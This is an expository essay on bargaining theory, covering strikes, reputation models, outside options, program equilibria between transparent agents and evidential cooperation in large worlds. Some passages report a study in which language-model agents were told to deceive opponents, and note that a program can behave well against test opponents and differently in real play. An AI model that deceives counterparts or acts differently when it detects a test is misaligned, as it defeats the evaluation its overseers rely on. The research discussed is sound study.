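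A player sometimes has to be compensated for cooperating while the other defects, which limits the range of possible agreements. Busch and Wen show this with two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each played between offers on how to split a surplus of 1. Mutual defection pays nothing in either version. In the milder one, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.6 and the cooperator loses 0.2. The defector can make up the 0.2 in the next offer and still gain 0.4, so patient players' shares can range from 0.3 to 0.7. In the harsher version, the defector gets 0.9 but the cooperator loses 1.1. The defector would have to give up more in compensation than it gained, so both players defect during any delay. The only equilibrium is then immediate agreement on a nearly equal split, so more damaging options can make the agreement easier to predict.

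When several agreements are possible, the agents may delay signing one even though the delay hurts them both. Suppose Ann and Bo expect to harm each other for a year and then sign an agreement that gives Ann 6 a year and Bo 4. Counting the year of harm, Ann averages 5.3 a year and Bo 3.3, so both would rather sign at once. They still wait, because each expects to do worse by departing from the plan. If Ann proposes the same agreement a year early, Bo refuses, and they move to the equilibrium that is worst for her, where she averages about 3.6, counting the year lost to the refusal. If Bo stops harming Ann early, they move to the equilibrium that is worst for him, and he averages about 2.7.

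Economists first noticed this in wage bargaining. A union that rejects an offer can strike or keep working at the old wage. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, let the union make that choice in every period. They found equilibria with several periods of strikes before a settlement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. They suggest that tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general may have the same explanation. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, also treated refusing an offer and striking as separate decisions, and found many equilibria.

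In an extension where the parties' patience changes over time, Rusinowska and Ozkardas (2015) found that equilibria with such wasteful strikes require a sufficiently low old wage. This is plausible because workers on a good contract have more to lose by striking and can do better by continuing to work.

These results show that a delay can sustain itself even when it lowers payoffs. They only weakly explain any particular delay, because they depend on both sides expecting the same sequence of punishments, and the model does not account for how they came to expect it.

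### A small chance that someone is stubborn

In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) get a much more precise answer by adding a little doubt about whether each player is rational. Ann is almost certainly an ordinary negotiator who maximizes her payoff, but there is a small chance that she is stubborn, meaning that she follows a fixed rule regardless of her payoff. One such rule is to demand 6, accept nothing less, and harm Bo until he agrees. Bo may be stubborn too, and each of them might follow any of several rules.

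At the start, each player announces a rule. A stubborn player announces its true rule, while an ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn and announce any of the possible rules. They then make demands and choose actions in each round. Either player can accept the other's standing offer at any moment, which turns it into an enforceable contract. If it were certain that neither player was stubborn, every division of the 10 would be an equilibrium in this model.

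Suppose Ann announces 6 and Bo announces 5, and both do harm while they wait. An ordinary player who stops pretending to be stubborn gets no better terms than the other's offer, because the other may still be stubborn and has no reason to give way to someone who has just shown that she is not. Each neighbour can therefore only give in or hold out and hope the other gives in, which is a war of attrition.

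Bo is offering Ann 5, and she gets −1 while she waits, so waiting costs her 6 a year. If Bo gives in, she gains 1 a year for good, which is worth 10 at an interest rate of 10%. She is willing to wait only if Bo gives in at a rate of at least 0.6 a year, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. If he gave in faster than that, she would never give in herself. So in equilibrium his rate is exactly 0.6. Waiting costs Bo 7 a year, because Ann is offering him 4 and he gets −3, so Ann's rate has to be 0.7. In general, with interest rate r:

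rate at which Ann gives in = r × (Ann's offer to Bo − Bo's payoff while waiting) ÷ (Bo's demand − Ann's offer to Bo)

Ann gives in faster, and this helps her. An ordinary Ann would probably have given in by now, so each month that she holds out makes it more likely that she is stubborn. If Bo initially puts the chance that she is stubborn at 1%, that probability grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and reaches certainty after about 6.6 years. Bo's reputation for stubbornness grows at only 0.6 a year and would take about 7.7 years. But once Bo is certain that Ann is stubborn, he has no reason to keep waiting unless he is stubborn too, so both reputations must reach certainty at the same time.

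Bo can catch up only by giving in at the very start with some probability. If he might have given in and did not, his reputation jumps. He needs it to jump from 1% to about 1.9%, which means giving in immediately 48% of the time. The calculation for larger demands, with Ann still asking for 6 and both still doing harm, comes out worse for him:

| Bo demands | Ann's rate of giving in | Bo's rate of giving in | Bo gives in at once, if the chance of stubbornness is 1% | Same, if it is one in a million |
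|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 48% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 73% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 93% | over 99.9% |

An ordinary Bo expects only 4 in every row. He sometimes gives in immediately, which brings him 4, and he would do that only if no other choice gave him more. Asking for more than 4 leaves Ann with less than 6 on average but doesn't raise his own expected payoff.

Ann's demand is so strong because Nash's solution of 6 and 4 gives each neighbour a gain of 7 over the no-deal payoffs when both are doing harm. If Bo asks for k more than 4, Ann is still offering him a gain of 7, but he is offering her only 7 − k. Both rates have the same denominator, k, so Ann's is always larger. The interest rate raises both in the same proportion, so it does not affect which is larger.

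The neighbours' actions during the delay matter as much as their demands. If Bo demanded 5 but left Ann alone, the rates would be 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for him, and he would have to give in at once 78% of the time instead of 48%. Harming her is worthwhile for Bo because she loses 2 and he loses 1. Likewise, if Ann demanded 6 but did no harm while Bo harmed her, her rate would be 0.3 and his 0.5, and she would have to give in instead of him. The best action during the delay is the one Nash recommended as a threat.

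Abreu and Pearce prove that this holds generally. Suppose each side's possible stubborn rules include demanding its Nash threat share while carrying out its Nash threat. As the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero on both sides, with neither chance becoming vastly larger than the other, every equilibrium gives both players almost exactly their Nash threat shares, which are 6 and 4 for the neighbours. Ann can secure nearly 6 by demanding 6 and harming Bo until he agrees, whichever equilibrium they are in.

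Bo might try a more elaborate rule, announcing that he will offer Ann 5 until the end of June and only 4 after that. Ann will let the deadline pass only if Bo is likely enough to give in when it arrives. She is comparing a certain 5 with a probability p of getting 6 and otherwise 4, so p has to be one half. If Bo does not give in at the deadline, his reputation for stubbornness doubles, which seems to help him.

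But Bo cannot repeat this unless he raises his offer in between. When Ann expects a better offer soon, she stops giving in until it comes. Bo will wait through that period only if she is likely to give in at the end of it, so if she doesn't, her reputation jumps too. Abreu and Pearce show that Ann's reputation still grows faster over the whole cycle. Their proof covers rules that respond to the other side's behaviour in complicated ways, and a player gains essentially nothing by using such rules instead of making the Nash demand and carrying out the Nash threat.

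The result describes a limit, which the example approaches slowly. With a 1% chance of stubbornness and Bo demanding 5, an ordinary Ann can expect only about 5.5. If Bo does not give in at once, the two go on harming each other, with about a 73% chance that one of them gives in within the next year. The outcome is also sensitive to small differences in reputation. If Bo were 2% likely to be stubborn and Ann 1%, she would lose her advantage. The split of 6 and 4 is a good forecast when both sides are almost certainly rational, but a much rougher one for people with a real reputation for stubbornness.

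### Who enforces the threat, and who enforces the deal

Nash's threat game relies on someone to enforce the threats if talks fail. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to choose among the game's equilibria. They then apply similar reasoning to bargaining with no fixed end and conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

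The example of the neighbours shows why one would expect this. Ann harms Bo while a deal is still possible, and each year of doing so lowers her own payoff by 1. But if she stopped, Bo would know that she was only pretending to be stubborn, and she would have to accept whatever he was offering. She therefore keeps carrying out the threat because of what she could gain from the eventual agreement, and needs no deposit, hired agent or arbitrator to hold her to it.

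The agreement itself still needs enforcement. In the 2007 model, Bo knows what he will get if he accepts Ann's terms, because the contract fixes it permanently. Abreu and Pearce point out that without such contracts, a small chance of stubbornness is not generally enough to single out one division. Two players who have both revealed that they are ordinary would be back in a game where almost any outcome is possible.

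In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson study players who have no court to enforce their agreement and can renegotiate it in every period. They assume that the players divide the gains from agreeing in fixed proportions, measured against what would happen if they disagreed in that period. The total payoff then has a single equilibrium value, although its division can still depend on past play. In their prisoner's dilemma, one player may be favoured because of past play. During a disagreement, that player would defect while the other cooperated in return for better treatment later. The favoured player gets better terms in the agreement because disagreement would go this way.

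Miller and Watson's players always reach agreement, so the disagreement never occurs. They expect that explaining real strikes would take something more, such as overoptimism or private information. In Fernandez and Glazer's model, strikes happen without either. Miller and Watson assume that when both sides can see a better deal, they take it, whereas in Fernandez and Glazer's equilibria the fear of worse terms can stop either side from proposing it.

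### Payoffs during delay and the option to quit

The no-deal payoffs discussed so far arrive while the talks continue. A negotiator may also be able to end the talks for good and take something else, which economists call an outside option. These two kinds of payoff affect the agreement differently, even when the amounts are the same.

Suppose again that harm is ruled out, and that Ann's payoff from being left alone rises from 2 to 4 a year while Bo's stays at 2. If Ann receives the 4 during the delay, she loses less by waiting than before, so Bo has to offer her more to get her to agree. Patient neighbours then divide the 10 into 6 for Ann and 4 for Bo.

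Now suppose that neither of them gets anything during a delay, and that Ann gets 4 a year only if she quits for good. Equally patient neighbours without outside options would split 5 and 5. Ann can threaten to leave unless she gets more, but leaving would bring her only 4, so Bo can ignore the threat and the split remains 5 and 5. If quitting were worth 6 to her, Bo would have to offer her 6 to keep her, and he would have no reason to offer more.

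An outside option therefore sets a minimum for the person who has it, and has no effect if the bargain already gives that person more. An analyst who overlooked this and used 4 and 0 as the disagreement point would predict a split of 7 and 3, which overstates Ann's share by 2. This is one reason why a better BATNA does not always bring more power, as Sebenius warned. The effect depends on whether the negotiator can receive its payoff without ending the talks.

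In a labour dispute, a temporary job during the strike raises a striker's payoff from delay, while a permanent job elsewhere is an outside option. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* lists several ways firms and unions try to improve their position during a strike. A firm may reduce its losses from holding out by stockpiling a 30-day inventory, making a mutual aid pact with its competitors or planning to hire replacement workers. A union may do the same by arranging strike benefits from its national organisation.

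Some of these advantages run out. *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991) studies workers whose payoffs decline as a strike goes on. Busch and Wen's method also covers payoffs that change from year to year, provided both sides know the sequence in advance. A temporary gain raises a player's share by much less than its size suggests, and the effect depends on when the gain arrives. When Ann makes the first offer and counts next year's payoffs at 90%, an extra 2 in every year of delay raises her share by about 0.95. An extra 2 in the second year alone, when she would be replying to Bo, raises it by only 0.18. In the first year alone it would add nothing, because she makes the offer that year.

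Some evidence suggests that real negotiators respond to the payoffs they receive before reaching agreement. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* examines how American unions choose between a strike and a holdout, in which workers stay on the job without a new contract. It mainly finds that the choice responds to economic and policy changes, which alter how attractive each threat is. The appeal of a holdout depends on what workers earn during it. This supports the assumption that unions choose their threats by comparing payoffs, but the paper does not test whether the resulting wages follow Nash's formula.

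An outside option can also protect the target of a threat. When both neighbours do harm while they wait, Bo's share is 4. Suppose he can move away at any time to a place where Ann cannot harm him, and get 4.5 a year there. He would leave rather than accept 4, so Ann has to offer him 4.5, which leaves her 5.5. If moving would bring him only 3.5, he would still get 4.

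## Bargaining between agents that can read or predict each other's decisions

A union and a firm learn about each other from what happens during a strike. Suppose instead that Ann and Bo each let a computer program decide for them, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. The neighbours exchange no offers or threats, but Bo's program can still treat Ann according to how she bargains, because her program's code shows which terms she would accept and what she would do without a deal.

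Game theorists call this a program game. Each neighbour chooses a program without seeing the other's choice. Each program receives the other's text as input and produces one of three actions: sign a contract that divides the 10 in a stated way, leave the other neighbour alone, or do harm. The project goes ahead if both sign the same contract. If only one signs, that counts as leaving the other neighbour alone, as in the enlarged table for the coco value. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither neighbour can gain by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

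### Programs that look for an exact copy

Suppose both neighbours submit this text:

> Read the other program. If its text is identical to this program's, sign the contract that gives Ann 5 and Bo 5. Otherwise, do harm.

The texts match, so both programs sign. If Ann submits anything else, Bo's program harms her, and she can get at most 0. If Bo submits anything else, he can get at most −2. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

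The programs also make the threat of harm believable without a deposit or a reputation, because Bo's program runs as he wrote it and Ann's program can read in advance what it will do. Programs can also enforce the deal themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, where no court punishes a defector, two copies of a program that cooperates only with its own copies will both cooperate.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. They trace it to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. They think it is a poor basis for cooperation because two groups that wrote slightly different versions would always defect against each other.

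Very small differences between the programs are enough to prevent cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written several papers on program games, gave two examples in episode *49* of the research podcast AXRP (2026). One programmer may leave an extra space, or may write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other wrote the same rule in reverse order. For Ann and Bo, a stray space would change the payoffs from 5 and 5 to −1 and −3. They could prevent this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but that would be ordinary negotiation.

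Looser checks of the text are easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's text for a particular word. As he remembered it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Responding to what the other program does

Bo would do better with a program that responds to what Ann's program does, however she wrote it. But two rules of this kind may have no consistent outcome, or more than one. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If Ann and Bo each promise to sign exactly when the other does, then either both sign or neither does, and the promises don't determine which will happen.

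Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards tough ones. Every pairing then has a definite outcome, and both spouses do well to hire flexible lawyers. But the lawyers have to recognise each other's type, which is easy in a small town and harder for two programs written independently.

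#### Proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Bo's version would sign the 5–5 contract if it could prove that Ann's program signs too, and would otherwise do harm. Assuming the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists if Ann's program does not sign, so nobody can trick Bo's program into signing alone.

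When Ann submits a program of the same kind, the two programs cooperate. This outcome is much less obvious. Each program signs only after proving that the other signs, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. Without hints, all of them got it wrong at first, and so did he.

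The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take any statement P. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem says that it can prove P itself. This sounds far too generous, but a proof system usually can't prove such a statement about its own reliability. In the neighbours' case it can, because the statement follows from the text of the programs:

1. By the text of Ann's program, if it is provable that Bo's program signs, then Ann's program signs.
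2. By the text of Bo's program, if it is provable that Ann's program signs, then Bo's program signs.
3. Suppose it is provable that both sign. Then it is provable that each one signs, so by steps 1 and 2 both do sign.
4. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if it is provable that both sign, then both sign".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both sign.

Each program finds this proof, and both sign. They avoid an infinite regress because one finite proof covers both programs, so neither has to retrace the other's reasoning about its own reasoning.

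A real program cannot search through every possible proof. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters, so that it always ends, and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Both programs defect if k is too small but cooperate if it is large enough, even if their limits and authors differ. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

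A program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other defects is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The same swap turns any proof about these programs into an equally long proof about the swapped versions. Two FairBots with enough room to search both cooperate, so two of the swapped programs both defect, even though their rule looks more trusting than FairBot's.

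The same symmetry shows that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. This had been an open problem. Mirror-image programs must take opposite actions, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. These results don't depend on the payoffs. If Ann and Bo both wrote "sign unless there is a proof that the other will do harm", and let their programs search long enough, the programs would harm each other.

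#### Simulation

Bo's program could also run Ann's program to see what it does. But if hers also runs his, his has to run hers again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does when paired with it.

If that probability is 10% and both neighbours use this method with the 5–5 contract, Bo's program usually runs Ann's, which usually runs Bo's, and so on. At each level, the program has a 10% chance of signing without running anything, so the chain has nine simulations on average and about a 0.5% chance of reaching fifty. Once a program signs and ends the chain, the program that ran it also signs, and so on up to the top. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and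 then copies the opponent's last move.

The remedy has a small drawback. If Ann's program never signs and leaves Bo alone, his program still signs 10% of the time and harms her the other 90%, so she gets 0.2 on average instead of 0, though this is still far below 5.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider simulation more practical than proof. If the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, but one can still run it. The method fails with three players, though, because each program has to run two others, each of those runs two more, and the simulations can multiply faster than the 10% chance of stopping ends them. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulations all stop at the same depth. They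 also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Proof and simulation both still work when programs differ only by stray spaces or rearranged sentences. It is less clear how much more robustness to require. Oesterheld said on AXRP that researchers have an intuitive idea of a robust program equilibrium but no formal definition. For example, it is not obvious how a program should treat another that cooperates 95% of the time.

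### What transparent agents can agree on

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, like those for repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, program equilibria can produce any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, and no others. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can guarantee themselves against an opponent intent on harming them. It is 0 for Ann and −2 for Bo.

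So the neighbours' shared text could just as well name a contract that gives Ann 9 and Bo 1. Bo would get 2 if Ann left him alone, but her program harms anyone who submits a different text. He gets 1 if he submits the shared text and −2 if he doesn't, so he submits it. A text that gives Ann 1 and Bo 9 is also an equilibrium. If the contract can also require payments out of their own pockets, Ann's share can be anything from 0 to 12. In Busch and Wen's model, patient neighbours without programs could sustain only shares between 4 and 7 for her.

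The outcome may not even be efficient. If both neighbours use the same program, which leaves alone anyone whose program has the same text and harms anyone whose program differs, both get 2 and the project never happens. Neither gains by changing only their own program.

Kalai and colleagues prove a broader folk theorem, in which commitment is voluntary. Either player can decline to use a commitment device and choose an action directly, which the other player's device cannot observe. Ann can still hold Bo to the split of 9 and 1, because her device can detect whether he has opted out, and she can instruct it to harm him if he has.

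Their theorem also covers agreements that need a joint lottery. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. The fair solution is to toss a coin for who gives way, which is worth 5 to each. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and the best equal payoff is only 3.125. Kalai and colleagues have the devices run a lottery that neither player controls. For example, each could choose heads or tails at random, with one player winning if the choices match and the other if they don't. Neither can improve their chances by choosing differently. (In the neighbours' example the contract can divide the 10 directly, so they do not need a lottery.)

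These theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to private information by letting agents commit to disclose what they know only if the other side does something in return. For instance, Bo's program might reveal how much harm would lower his payoff, but only to a program that would not use this information to extract concessions from him.

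Mutual transparency therefore makes agreements enforceable, but it does not determine which agreement the agents reach, even if their programs get better at reading each other. Suppose Ann's program signs only a 6–4 contract, Bo's signs only a 5–5 contract, and both search for proofs. Each correctly finds no proof that the other will sign its contract, so both do harm. Programs could have instructions to renegotiate in such cases, but those instructions would also have to specify terms.

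If Bo can read Ann's program but she can't read his, she has the advantage of committing first. She submits a program that signs only if she gets 9 and harms him otherwise, and Bo reads it and signs. Because he could predict her, he gets 4 less than he would from an equal split. He is vulnerable because Ann can count on him to make the best reply to whatever he predicts. He would be safer if she could also read his program and saw that it refuses such terms.

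### When the reading is imperfect

The neighbours need threats of harm only for agreements that leave one of them with less than 2. If each program signs the 5–5 contract with a matching program and otherwise leaves the other neighbour alone, a neighbour who refuses gets 2 instead of 5, so neither gains by refusing. The same is true of any division that gives each of them more than 2.

This distinction matters when programs can only partly see each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the ordinary equilibria of the original game. For Ann and Bo, the threat of harm disappears, because neither program can distinguish a refusal from an acceptance. Bo could secretly replace his program with one that leaves Ann alone, and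 get 2. Any contract they sign must therefore give each at least 2, so Ann's share must lie between 2 and 8.

Testing Ann's program gives Bo less protection than reading it. If he can only run it against a few sample opponents, she can write a program that behaves well against those and differently elsewhere. Testing gives him some protection only if her program can't distinguish the test from the real negotiation.

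Agents may also misread each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well large language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models may well do better.

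Errors at that rate would substantially lower the neighbours' payoffs. Suppose both programs are willing to sign the 5–5 contract, but each has an independent 12% chance of misreading the other as unwilling. If they harm each other when they see no match, Ann averages about 4.0 and Bo 3.7. If they leave each other alone, both average 4.3. So agents that often misread each other have a reason to prefer mild fallbacks, provided neither is trying to push the other below 2.

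In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent could see its opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

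After the first round, another language model classified only 9.9% of the new programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the programs soon stopped inspecting the opponent's code while they ran, and relied on the history of play instead. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive agents could each take over and remain stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers always won. This is reasonable evidence that such agents read each other's code and adapt to it, but little evidence of what they would agree on in a bargain, because neither game has a surplus to divide by contract.

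### Leverage across games

Ann can also use one dealing with Bo to influence what he does in another. Suppose harm is ruled out, so each neighbour gets 2 if they fail to agree on how to divide the 10. Before they divide it, each decides whether to help the other with something else. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would have a reason to help if this were their only dealing.

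They then divide the 10 in an ultimatum game. A coin toss decides who proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses it. Ann's policy is to help Bo, then settle for 5 if he helped her but insist on 7 if he did not, whoever proposes.

| | From helping (Ann, Bo) | From dividing the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo helps | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Bo does not help | −1, 2 | 7, 3 | 6, 5 |

Bo does better by helping. If he doesn't help, Ann demands an extra 2, which exactly makes up for the help she didn't get, so she ends with 6 either way. Bo accepts a share of 3 because without a deal he would get only 2.

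Ann has leverage over Bo because she controls something he wants. Bo gains 3 from a 5–5 deal compared with no deal, so she can take at most 3 from him. If helping her reduced his payoff by more than that, he would refuse and go without a deal.

The helping doesn't have to come first if Ann can read Bo's program, because she can then tell whether he would help without seeing him do it. Suppose the neighbours choose their programs and then toss a coin. On heads, they play only the helping game, and the programs cannot read each other. On tails, they only divide the 10, and the programs can read each other. Ann's program then works out what Bo's program would have done on heads, and insists on 7 if Bo's would not have helped.

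A program that helps gives Bo an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3, and one that doesn't gives him ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, so he should submit one that helps. Only one of the two games takes place, so nothing that happens in the helping game can affect how they divide the 10. When they divide it, Ann responds to what Bo would have done in the helping game. The method would work equally well if the helping game came a year after the division, or if the two games took place at the same time in different cities.

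Ann can collect only on tails, so the probabilities matter. If the chance of the helping game is p, she needs an extra 2p/(1 − p) in the division to make up for the missing help. When p is above 60%, that is more than the 3 she can take. When p is above 75%, even taking the full 3 would not be enough to make Bo help.

Bo's choice is easy if he chooses a program before the coin toss, because his program then causally affects how Ann's program treats him. The choice is harder if he decides for himself after the coin has landed heads and Ann only predicts his decision. He then knows that the division will not take place and that helping will reduce his payoff by 1. A causal decision theorist would not help, and Ann, foreseeing this, would have insisted on 7 if the coin had landed tails. Bo gets the better average payoff only if he follows the policy he would have wanted to commit to before the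 toss. Carlsmith suspects that a workable decision theory needs this kind of reasoning.

If the programs can read each other in both games, whether Bo helps may depend on how Ann would divide the 10, while her division depends on whether he would help. The same circularity arises when two programs respond to each other within a single game, and proof or simulation can resolve it in the same way.

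Even with leverage, Ann can lose by helping. If Bo's program neither helps nor accepts a share of 3, she gives up 1 for nothing and ends with a total of 1, when she could have had at least 2 by not helping. She would be fully protected only if she held collateral, meaning something of Bo's that is worth at least 1 to her and she can keep without his consent.

If the neighbours can harm each other, both have more leverage. Ann can reduce Bo's payoff from 5 to −2, a loss of 7 instead of 3, and Bo can reduce Ann's from 5 to 0. Ann could use this power to make Bo help even if helping reduced his own payoff much more than it does now. She could also make him help while giving nothing in return, since he would still prefer that to −2.

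## Bargaining between agents whose decisions are correlated but who never meet

Suppose Ann and Bo move so far apart that nothing can pass between them, not even a message or a copy of a program. Ann wants songbirds to thrive everywhere, and Bo wants old buildings to survive everywhere. Ann can spend money on the old buildings near her, which costs her 1 and is worth 3 to Bo, although he will never hear of it. Bo can do the same for the songbirds near him, which costs him 1 and is worth 3 to Ann.

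If both agents help, each ends up 2 better off than if neither does. But they cannot make offers, see what the other did, or reward or punish each other afterwards. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, imagines such agents in separate rooms. Each acts only in its own room, and none can be sure the others exist.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that we may be in this position ourselves. If the universe is large enough, it contains civilisations that we can never reach, and some of their inhabitants reason much as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

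### When helping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that Bo helps if Ann helps, and q the probability that he helps if she doesn't. Ann expects 3p − 1 if she helps and 3q if she doesn't, so she does better by helping when

3 × (p − q) > 1

Her choice to help must therefore raise the probability that Bo helps by more than one third. If Bo helps with probability 0.8 when she helps and 0.3 when she doesn't, she expects 1.4 from helping and 0.9 from not helping. Even if Bo is 90% likely to help, she should keep her money if that probability doesn't depend on her choice. If Bo's choice is equally likely to match hers whether or not she helps, the probability of a match must be above two thirds for helping to be worthwhile.

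An agent that counts only causal effects never helps, because it takes the probability of Bo's help, r, as given and so expects 3r − 1 if it helps and 3r if it doesn't. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves this for any number of agents, whatever they believe about each other's values. The only Nash equilibrium is for each agent to serve only its own values. The proof assumes that an agent's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each place. This fits someone who wants as many songbirds as possible, but not someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere.

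In a large world, Ann's decision is also evidence about what agents who share her values will do. When another songbird lover spends money on buildings, Ann loses because there are fewer songbirds. Suppose there are equal and very large numbers of songbird lovers and building lovers. If Ann helps, the probability that each songbird lover helps rises by s, and the probability that each building lover helps rises by t. For each pair of one songbird lover and one building lover, she expects to gain 3t and lose s. Her own loss of 1 is negligible compared with these totals, so she should help if t is more than a third of s.

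Even a very weak correlation can therefore be enough, as long as it isn't much weaker with strangers than with like-minded agents. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks this condition plausibly fails, because agents may be far more correlated with those who share their values. If s were 10% and t were 2%, Ann would lose by helping. Nobody has measured s or t, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

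In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld points out that Ann may have reason to help someone who can do nothing for her, if agents who can help her but get nothing from her in return reason the same way. For example, Ann might help Bo, Bo might help a third agent, and the third agent might help Ann.

### Settling on an exchange rate

The agents still have to decide how much to help. Suppose Bo is richer, so that he can spend up to 2 on songbirds while Ann can spend only 1 on buildings. If Ann spends her 1 and Bo spends b, she gains 3b − 1 and he gains 3 − b. Both come out ahead for any b between one third and 2, and several rules for choosing b sound reasonable:

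| Rule | Bo spends | Ann gains | Bo gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as much as the other does | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximise the product of the gains (Nash) | 1⅔ | 4 | 1⅓ |
| Help whenever it gives the other more than it costs you | 2 | 5 | 1 |

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* proposes something close to the last rule, which requires a way to compare Ann's payoffs with Bo's. All three rules are Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone does not determine which to use.

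If Ann and Bo could talk, they would bargain over b. Correlation is a poor substitute for talking when their situations differ, because Ann may be confident that Bo reasons as she does and still not know which of his possible choices corresponds to hers. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests that agents decide on abstract rules of cooperation instead of particular actions. It is clearer what following the same rule would mean for someone else, although the agents would still have to arrive at the same rule.

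For this reason Treutlein treats the situation as a bargaining problem, although the agents never negotiate. He proves that agents who want a Pareto-optimal outcome must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. To see why, suppose that helping has diminishing returns. Ann counts Bo's payoff half as much as her own, so she stops helping when giving up another 1 of her own payoff would bring him only 2. Bo counts both payoffs equally, so he stops when giving up another 1 would bring her only 1. Because their weights differ, they stop short of a Pareto-optimal outcome. If each gave up a little more at those rates, Ann would break even and Bo would gain.

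The theorem does not determine which weights to use. Oesterheld suggested rescaling each agent's payoffs so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then adding them up. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended this kind of rescaling as a way to give everyone an equal say.

Treutlein objects that maximizing the sum of the players' payoffs, rescaled to vary equally, can leave an agent worse off than no cooperation at all. In his example, the first player can give up 1 to bring the second player 3. The second player cannot benefit the first, and its only other option would hurt them both. The two players' payoffs already vary equally, so rescaling does not change their relative sizes, and the sum is largest when the first player gives up 1 and gets nothing back. A player who can foresee this has no reason to take part.

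He would rather choose the agreement first and work out the weights from it. The Nash agreement in the table corresponds to counting Bo's payoff three times as much as Ann's. With those weights, each 1 that Bo gives up lowers the weighted total by as much as Ann's gain raises it. He therefore can't work out from the weights alone how much to give up, and has to aim at the agreement itself.

#### Nash's solution as a focal point

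A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to notice it too. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a focal point for distant agents. It is simple, follows from plausible axioms, and is the result of several models of ordinary bargaining.

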